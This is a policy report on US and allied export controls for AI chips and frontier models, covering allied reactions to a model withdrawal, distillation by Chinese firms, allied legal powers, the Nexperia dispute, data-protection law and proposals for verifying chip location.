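The G7 leaders met in France three days after the letter and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models (Stargardter (2026), *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). French President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that Washington took the danger seriously but called the response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday (2026)). The European Commission said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions (Chandler (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*).

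Security specialists objected on the more practical ground that allied defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

The US State Department answered that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technology "are not mutually exclusive", The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary for economic affairs, said a careful release protected friends and partners from attack. His argument is a fair defence of limiting who gets Mythos 5, but a weaker defence of giving allies no warning.

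Macron's main argument was the commercial one that nobody will buy American AI if Washington can switch it off at any moment. He said France would invest more in its own AI industry as insurance. Politicians elsewhere in Europe used the episode to call for "AI sovereignty", and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals.

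These statements were easy to make, and no published figures show how many customers left American providers. Fable was back before most could have rebuilt their systems around another model. But the worry outlasted the 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners. In July the head of BIS told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the Anthropic directive and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for future releases but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Allies still have no published rules on when Washington would cut off access again or how to stay on the approved list.

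An open-weight model can't be switched off once a customer has downloaded it, so a European ministry that fears a repeat of what happened in June has a reason to keep one running. The best open-weight models are Chinese. This would complicate joint controls, because the US government would find it harder to persuade the ministry's government to restrict Chinese models or to press its own developers not to publish weights.

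### How much can a rival copy by asking questions?

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but a company that breaks those terms mostly risks losing its accounts.

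Collecting a model's answers in bulk is hard to detect because it takes little money and few questions per account. At $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a developer would pay $25,000 for a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. If it spread the work over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would ask ten questions a day, fewer than many ordinary users do. The accounts can be in any country where the provider sells, so a reseller in a third country can give Chinese developers access despite a block on China.

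*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much a smaller model can gain from training on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own large model, R1. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, which took much more computing power.

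An outsider could probably extract less from Claude or GPT than DeepSeek's experiment suggests. DeepSeek could record all of R1's written reasoning, while American providers often show customers only a summary. The smaller model was also already competent before it was trained on R1's output, and someone had to pay for that earlier training.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation is theft or normal practice. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

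None of them gave a measured estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Release dates can't settle the question, because a developer that relied on copying and one with good engineers but too few chips would both trail American releases by some months. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows when American providers get better at closing accounts used for copying. Even then, a copier could switch to the provider that monitors its customers least, or to an open model trained on a closed model's outputs.

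### How far behind are the open models?

Developers in China, France and the United States publish the weights of strong models. In late October 2026, France's Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

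Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in the company's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo failed Amazon's tasks more than twice as often as Opus, but it cost a tenth as much to run. If a user can check the results automatically, it may be worth letting the cheaper model try several times. Two independent attempts at 65% would succeed 88% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again.

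Running a large open model doesn't take many chips. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the eight H200s in a single server have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Chip controls can limit how many people a Chinese company serves with such a model, but they can't realistically keep a weapons laboratory from running one copy.

Restrictions on closed models therefore withhold only the capabilities that the best open model lacks. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and at times by only four. The gap also varies with the task. There was none for the simple vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but no other model matched Mythos 5 on the hardest attacks when it came out. An agreement between Washington and Paris to stop publishing weights would hardly change what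 restrictions can withhold, because the Chinese models would still be available.

A lead of several months can still be valuable in cybersecurity if defenders use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equivalent. American operators of critical infrastructure had that head start from 26 June. Allied banks and power companies run much of the same software, but when the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

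## Why do allies set different rules on trade with China?

Allied governments differ in what their laws let them control, what their companies would lose from controls, and how they see the risk from China. Legal limits explain only part of the difference, because most of the allies that make chips or chipmaking machines could legally control more than they do.

| Government | Export powers | What its companies could lose | How it explains its policy |
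|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Own list of goods, no list of companies | 27% of ASML's revenue (2025) | Protects security, names no country |
| Germany | Own list of goods, no list of companies | Sales of optics and other parts | Same rules for all destinations |
| Japan | Own list of goods, company list for weapons risks | About half of equipment sales (2024) | Protects security, names no country |
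| South Korea | Can follow lists agreed with partners | Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories | Economic security needs joint action |
| Taiwan | Own lists of goods and companies, special rule for China | Chinese customers | Chips help to protect the island |
| United Kingdom | Own list of goods, power to undo takeovers | Licences for chip designs | Cooperate, compete and challenge |
| Singapore | Controls on listed goods, including goods in transit | Data centres, trade | Protects its name as a trusted hub |
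| Malaysia | Permits for US AI chips | Data centres | Accepts US limits on US companies |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Mainly conditions in US chip deals | Supply of US chips | Works with both powers |

### What can each government control?

Every ally that makes chips or chipmaking machines requires licences for the goods on the Wassenaar list. In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 survey, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston found that these governments can generally control other goods as well. This lets them act without waiting for a new Wassenaar entry, which needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years.

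The Dutch and Japanese governments can control goods outside the Wassenaar list on their own, as their laws and their use of those laws show. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter disagree in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from spring 2026.

Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses) lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used it in 2023 to control chipmaking machines that the Wassenaar Arrangement didn't cover, and extended the controls in September 2024 and January 2025. Article 48 of Japan's 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require a licence where an export could obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". Japan used it in 2023 to control 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

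Benson and Linafelter's claim would have fitted South Korea better. Until August 2024, Korean law tied the country's control list to the international export control regimes. An amendment now also lets the government follow "equivalent" multilateral cooperation, which could mean a deal among a few countries. By early 2025, the government had not used the amendment to restrict advanced chip technology.

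The paper's claim about a formal new regime for deep ultraviolet machines is better supported. It predicts that joining one would take long legislative work in the Netherlands and Japan, even though either government can already add a machine to its own export control list.

The EU sets a common list of controlled goods, but member states decide on licences, investigate exporters and prosecute them. A member state can approve every application it receives. The European Commission has acknowledged that it lacks the legal power to adopt uniform export controls. The Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy have all added national controls, but a machine on the Dutch list doesn't automatically need a licence when it leaves Germany. The EU can target particular Chinese companies through sanctions, but only if all member governments agree.

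The largest legal gap concerns goods made abroad. CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), so an ally's controls usually don't cover goods its companies make in other countries. In 2019, for example, Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese companies responded by moving production to their Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. ASML could hardly move its lithography factories this way, but a maker of chemicals or simple parts might be able to move production.

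Allies also have weaker powers than the United States to restrict sales to named buyers. The EU and its members have no counterpart to the US Entity List. Japan's list covers organisations with possible links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and South Korea's follows UN sanctions. Taiwan has gone furthest, requiring licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment going to China and adding Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, to its company list in June 2025.

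Allies also set different rules on what help their people may give Chinese chipmakers. Since 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they use no American equipment. The allies in the CSIS survey restrict such services mainly when they involve weapons, and they don't count advanced chipmaking as weapons work. A Dutch engineer could therefore do a job in Shanghai that an American would need a licence to do. However, the Dutch government has reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service some machines in China. Taiwan and South Korea partly close this gap with laws that protect industrial secrets.

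Britain added chip and quantum technologies to its own control list in April 2024 without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act also covers listed goods that only pass through its port. Malaysia based its permit rule for AI chips on its Strategic Trade Act. In the Gulf, national export law matters less than the terms the United States sets. U.S. approvals of chip exports to Humain and G42 in November 2025 came with security and reporting requirements.

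Even a government with the necessary powers may use them slowly. The Netherlands and Japan announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase was probably ordinary growth, but the advance notice gave Chinese chipmakers a good reason to buy early.

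Officials may also overstate the limits of their laws. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would need new legislation. Law is an obstacle to an allied foreign direct product rule or an EU company blacklist, but it is a poor explanation for why a country leaves a particular machine off its national export control list.

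### What would their companies lose?

ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16% in the United States, according to CSIS. Japan's equipment makers, the largest of which is Tokyo Electron, depended on China even more. Around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

Dutch and Japanese sales of chipmaking equipment to China may not last, whatever the allies decide. In December 2025 China told its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Chinese companies still meet only about 1% of the country's need for lithography machines, so ASML is in less immediate danger of losing sales than companies whose machines are easier to copy. If Dutch and Japanese companies are going to lose their Chinese customers anyway, export controls would cost them less, but they also have a reason to sell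 as much as possible first.

South Korea is exposed partly through the factories its companies own in China, which are harder to redirect than sales. In 2020 and 2021, SK Hynix and Samsung invested more than $20 billion to buy or build plants in Dalian and Xi'an. These plants need foreign machines, and the companies have relied on one-year waivers to import deep ultraviolet equipment. Dutch or Japanese controls on this equipment can therefore also hurt Korean companies.

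In 2022 about 60% of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China. That figure overstates the country's dependence on Chinese demand, because it includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble their products in China and sell them elsewhere. A Chinese import ban would still interrupt those chip sales.

Malaysia and Singapore could lose business hosting other people's chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, CNA reported. On 6 December 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the US restrictions, which he said could affect tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026). Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the new US rule on remote access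 could end the region's data-centre boom.

The Gulf states' AI plans depend on American chips, and a Gulf company that helped a Chinese customer could lose its supply. G42, an Emirati AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Because G42 could lose more by keeping its Chinese ties than by cutting them, Washington can influence the UAE more easily than the Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines that American companies can't get elsewhere.

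### Do US rules favour American companies?

An ally has several reasons to think that US export controls serve American commercial interests. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies, which gives them an advantage over local data-centre operators in Malaysia and Singapore. In its press release announcing the rule, BIS also committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". However, Washington may have exempted American companies only because it can supervise them more easily.

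The sale of H200 chips to China looks worse to the Netherlands than to the United States. In *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, Tan (2026) points out that making an H200 requires ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands agreed at high cost not to sell to China. Nvidia can now sell China chips made with those machines, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. Tan concludes that allies will not keep complying if the United States changes the rules to suit itself.

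American equipment makers have the reverse complaint. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export rules, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal with the Netherlands and Japan let Dutch and Japanese companies export goods and services to China that their American competitors could not. The deal included no company blacklist, no limits on the work of Dutch or Japanese citizens and no controls aimed at China's own equipment industry. The Dutch and Japanese have since expanded their control lists, but the gap hasn't closed, and it is one reason for the MATCH Act, a US bill on equipment controls.

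Both complaints are justified, because each government has set its strictest controls where others bear much of the cost. Neither side can therefore take the other's security argument at face value, although this pattern doesn't prove that commerce is either side's real motive. This makes it harder to build the trust that cooperation in an assurance game depends on.

### How do governments describe the risk?

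In 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, called the country's export control policy "country-neutral". Officials judged each application by the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. Even so, the country's intelligence service named China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security that year, and a 2020 defence ministry memo had warned that chipmaking exports raised the chance of a NATO member one day facing advanced weapons.

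The Dutch dispute with Washington is therefore mostly about who decides. On 26 November 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the US bill went much too far. He feared that ASML might have to stop all business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). A week earlier, the government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

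Germany long believed that trade would gradually change authoritarian countries. The war in Ukraine weakened that belief, and in its 2023 China strategy the government promised to review export lists in light of new technology and China's policy of military-civil fusion. But when American officials asked Germany in 2024 to stop shipments to China of optical parts from Zeiss, an ASML supplier, the government was reluctant, though that July it added some chip-inspection and etching equipment to its national list. German officials told CSIS that their export rules apply in principle to all countries and that singling one out would require sanctions.

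Japan's trade minister said the 2023 controls were not aimed at any particular country. The government's stated aim for the chip industry is to keep Japan "strategically essential and strategically independent" as the United States and China compete. A country with that aim wants to keep selling products that others can't do without, and a complete break with China would make that harder.

South Korea's government has been cautious about restricting trade with China because the country depends on exports and fears Chinese retaliation. Its trade minister said in September 2024 that "economic security requires more than unilateral action". Taiwan's government has the strongest security motive because the island faces a threat of invasion. Former president Tsai Ing-wen described the chip industry as a "silicon shield" that discourages an attack by making the island valuable to the world. That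 gives Taiwan a reason to keep its best technology at home, away from China and, to some extent, from friendly countries.

Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 promising to cooperate with China, compete with it and challenge it as each case required. It inherited a strong power over foreign ownership, which ministers had used in November 2022 to order Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, to sell most of the country's largest chip factory, in Newport, on national security grounds.

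Singapore presents the matter as one of reputation. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that its government said on 16 November 2026 that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. That position concerns dishonest companies and doesn't commit Singapore to the American view of which Chinese customers are dangerous.

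Malaysia's government has been more openly torn. On 1 December, Anwar voiced concern about the US rule but said Malaysia also had to consider the American companies investing in its chip industry, The Straits Times reported. Saudi Arabia and the UAE want both American chips and trade with China, which is the largest buyer of Saudi oil. They have promised to keep the chips secure but have not agreed to treat China as an adversary.

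Many allies control some of the same goods as the United States without sharing its aim of staying ahead in AI. A government worried about weapons may think it enough to refuse a few dangerous customers. CSIS argues that this will fail, as it did for the United States before 2022, because Chinese military buyers can use civilian front companies. It says allies need controls on all of China. A country-neutral rule can have the same effect as such controls if officials refuse every important Chinese application, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not start from a presumption of denial.

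### Why does Chinese retaliation hit some allies harder?

China can punish a country by withholding goods it needs, and it has expanded its legal powers to do so. Its 2024 regulation on dual-use exports created a Control List of foreign companies, much like the US Entity List, and allows Beijing to control foreign-made goods produced with Chinese technology. These are legal powers that most American allies lack. In December 2024, a day after the United States widened its chip controls, China banned US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons.

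Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, give China even more power because it refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them. The requirement applied to every destination, so European and Japanese carmakers ran short of the magnets they use in motors, even though their governments hadn't started the dispute.

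The United States is large enough to negotiate relief from Chinese export controls. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months as part of its trade talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The same day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its own suspension of the ownership rule for the Entity List by two months, as its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) sets out. The Chinese announcement covered only American organisations. An ally has to hope that Washington includes its problems in the deal, or negotiate for itself with much less to offer.

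Japan has the longest experience of Chinese trade retaliation. In 2010 China held back rare earths during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to anyone else whose use of them would strengthen it. Both disputes showed Japanese companies how China might respond to further chip controls, though neither was about chips. When Japan announced more equipment controls in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

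South Korea also has reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In 2017, after it agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese shops of Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land. The Netherlands is exposed for a different reason, which is that its government alone licenses exports of ASML's machines. An EU-wide decision would make it harder for Beijing to single out one member.

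In the two-ally game with g = 3, an ally did better by controlling if it thought its partner was more than 57% likely to do the same. If China retaliates by imposing a cost of 2 on any ally that controls, controlling is worth 10p − 6 on average and staying open is still worth 3p, so p must exceed 6/7, or about 86%, for controlling to be the better choice. If retaliation costs more than 3, the ally stays open even when it is certain that its partner will control.

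The threat of retaliation also helps explain why allied rules avoid naming China and why governments often act quietly. CSIS describes Dutch and Japanese steps against advanced Chinese factories as often discreet, partly to limit retaliation. But discretion weakens coordination, because partners can't be sure a control exists if they can't see it.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, which Britain forced to sell its Newport factory, makes some of the simplest chips. Its transistors and similar parts control lights, airbags and power supplies in cars. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and has its biggest factory in Hamburg, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Wingtech, a Chinese group, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion).

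The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia, a separate company, stayed off the list, but the planned ownership rule would cover it. In June 2025 American officials told Dutch diplomats that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, was a problem. "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced," they said, according to court papers quoted in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

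Nexperia's European executives had their own dispute with Zhang, who refused the independent supervisory board and Western shareholder they wanted. According to court papers, Zhang dismissed several managers and ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, though it needed only about a third of that. Judges found that this "bordered on recklessness".

On 30 September 2025, the day BIS published the ownership rule, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions if they could harm the company or Europe's chip supply, while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). In a separate case brought by company officials, an Amsterdam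 court suspended Zhang in early October and put nearly all the voting rights in Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.

Karremans told parliament that no foreign country had applied pressure. The wafer order and the dismissals support the claim that the government had its own reasons. But the June minutes record a clear American demand, and the government later acknowledged in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it had been working "from day one" to secure an exemption for Nexperia from the US rule. Most likely, the American rule made an existing problem urgent.

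China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the Dutch action "robbery in legal disguise". By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning of factory closures, and Honda shut down production in Mexico. Carmakers couldn't simply switch suppliers, because chips for parts such as airbags must first pass long reliability tests.

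Presidents Trump and Xi ended the immediate crisis with a trade truce in which the United States delayed its ownership rule for a year and China promised to let Nexperia's chips flow again. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, calling China's steps a show of goodwill. Although the Netherlands had taken the unusual step of seizing control of the company's decisions, the United States and China settled the terms on which its chips came back. Tan argues that unilateral American controls can therefore leave allies exposed to harm from disputes between the United States and China.

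The truce left Nexperia's Chinese operations split from the rest of the company. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and found that the split had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* shows that the Chinese side has since found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

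Wingtech and Nexperia are also suing each other, each in its home country. In May Wingtech asked a court in Dongguan to award it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and restore its control of Nexperia, and in August the court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia is claiming that sum from Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands.

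On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. A company under such an order has to give up claims in one country to obey a court in another. Wingtech is appealing and maintains that the ruling has no force in China.

The court also allowed its appointed officials to look for new investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and become a minority owner of the rest, which it rejected as expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. They say, however, that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. If the US ownership rule returns when its suspension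 ends on 10 January 2027, Nexperia will need an American exemption or a different majority owner, and China may retaliate again if the Netherlands helps to arrange a change of owner.

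## What do privacy and data laws allow governments and companies to check?

The November 2026 rule calls for data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, and many of the records they need are outside the United States. European privacy law is strict, but it protects data about people. Because the American rule is about companies, a cloud operator can usually tell an official which company rents its chips, who owns that company and how much computing it uses without sharing much personal data. Confidentiality clauses, owners hidden behind offshore companies and foreign regulators' lack of power to request information are bigger obstacles than privacy law.

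### What does enforcement need to know?

| Fact | Who holds it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Which company the customer is | Cloud operator, company registers | Confidentiality clauses |
| Its parent companies | Customer, company registers | Secretive offshore registers |
| The people who own or run it | Customer, ownership registers | Privacy law |
| How much computing it uses | Cloud operator | Confidentiality clauses, trade secrets |
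| What it uses the computing for | Customer, partly the operator | Confidentiality, privacy law if the files describe people |
| Where the chips are | Operator, sometimes the chip designer | Few legal limits, but false paperwork |

Know-your-customer checks, which establish who a provider's customer is and who owns it, cover the first three rows. EU law requires banks to make these checks but puts no similar general duty on cloud companies. A German limited company's list of shareholders is public. If the shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, public records usually don't show who owns that holding company, and the provider has to ask the customer for documents.

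Usage is easier to check. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record chip type, hours used and power drawn for billing and fraud detection. But each provider sees only the work done on its own systems, so a customer can hide its total usage by splitting the work among several providers.

The purpose of a customer's computing is the hardest thing to check. Ansari reports that software trained on such records has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 jobs would still misclassify about 500, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. The method also can't determine whether the US exemption for recommender systems applies, because training a recommender is also AI training.

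### What does EU law protect?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable living people. This includes an engineer's name, work email address and login records, and the name of an individual shareholder, but generally not a company's name, corporate parent or chip-hours.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. One of these is a "legal obligation", which must come from EU or member-state law. A cloud operator that checks customers to comply with American law would therefore normally have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and weigh them against those of the person concerned. Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5, it may collect only what it needs for its purpose. It could probably collect the name of whoever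 signed the contract, but not copies of every engineer's passport.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one country's prosecutors ask another's for evidence. A company may still use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, but these fit a BIS inquiry badly. The EU's 2023 decision on transfers to the United States doesn't cover BIS, because it applies only to certified companies. The exception for important public interests applies only if EU or national law recognises the interest. Another exception allows occasional transfers that a particular legal claim requires.

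Company records have a weaker shield in the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Under its Article 32, cloud providers must prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or national law. If a foreign order creates such a conflict and no international agreement supports it, the provider may comply only under three conditions:

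- The foreign legal system requires orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific.
- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take account of interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider must then hand over as little as the order permits. It must also tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

These conditions apply only if the disclosure conflicts with another law, such as one protecting trade secrets. Without such a conflict, Article 32 doesn't stop a provider from voluntarily telling BIS that a customer rents 1,500 chips.

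### The CLOUD Act and Japanese law

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid American order, even if the data is stored abroad. It applies to data an American company keeps on servers in Frankfurt, but not to data held by a German operator with no American presence. The Act covers warrants, court orders and subpoenas issued under the Stored Communications Act, so BIS can't use it to browse foreign customer lists.

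An American provider that receives such an order for personal data in Germany may face a conflict between the order and Article 48. The CLOUD Act provides for agreements that can resolve such conflicts by letting each country's investigators seek data directly from the other's providers in serious criminal cases. Britain and Australia have signed these agreements with the United States.

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information also protects only people, not companies. A company generally needs a person's consent to send their data abroad, unless the destination country or the recipient offers equivalent protection. The exceptions for legal duties and for helping public bodies cover duties under Japanese law and help for Japanese authorities. Datasection could therefore tell BIS how many chips Tencent uses, if its contracts allow, but would normally need the consent of Tencent's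 engineers to name them. Japanese telecoms law protects the secrecy of communications, including those of companies, so an operator would have to be more careful with network traffic than with bills.

### How can timing show where a chip is?

Documents can give a false address for a chip, but the chip can't answer a distant server faster than light allows. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the proposed check starts with a "landmark" server at a known location, which sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The time limits how far away it can be:

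maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between a chip and a server. A chip in Johor that responds to a server in Singapore in two milliseconds is at most 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 if the signal went through air in a straight line. Combining the limits from several servers narrows the chip's possible location.

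The operator can slow a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near, while a slow one may only mean a poor connection. In tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the method located an Nvidia B200 to within 44 km and placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but perhaps not northern Vietnam from southern China.

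Smugglers can defeat the location check in several ways. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location. A computer in Johor could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. If the response isn't tied to a particular chip, a relay near the landmark can fake the location without a stolen key. Smugglers can also fake the signals if the check uses GPS instead. Or they can disconnect the chip, which raises an alarm but doesn't reveal where it went.

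Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, because those chips are where they should be.

Nvidia's H100 can already support a basic version of chip tracking. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), researchers have built a prototype for it, and Nvidia is developing its own system using company-run servers. Representative Bill Foster, who helped draft the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could implement the safeguards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

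### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 8 December 2026, House Republicans released an annual defence bill that includes chip-tracking requirements. The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

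The most detailed public guide to the plan is the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the defence bill in June. Commerce would have 210 days to recommend methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to impose them. It could choose between:

- regular inspections or stocktakes at the approved site
- confirmation by an American or other trusted company that all the chips are accounted for
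- timed replies to landmark servers
- other methods that give enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and user. The rules would have to explain how companies can comply in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws, and allow for "flexible approaches" there. This would let a German operator prove a chip's location without giving Commerce its engineers' names.

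The Chip Security Act's requirement would apply to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it wouldn't cover those already smuggled into China. It also wouldn't cover chips inside the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March version because it called for "periodic" inspections. An operator that knows the inspection date can borrow chips to replace missing ones or remove incriminating ones. The June text has the same wording, though the Commerce Department could still make the visits unannounced.

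### Could a tracking system hide a switch?

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing American calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. But the American debate had included remote shut-off, and Reuters reported that US Representative Bill Foster's original plan had rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up.

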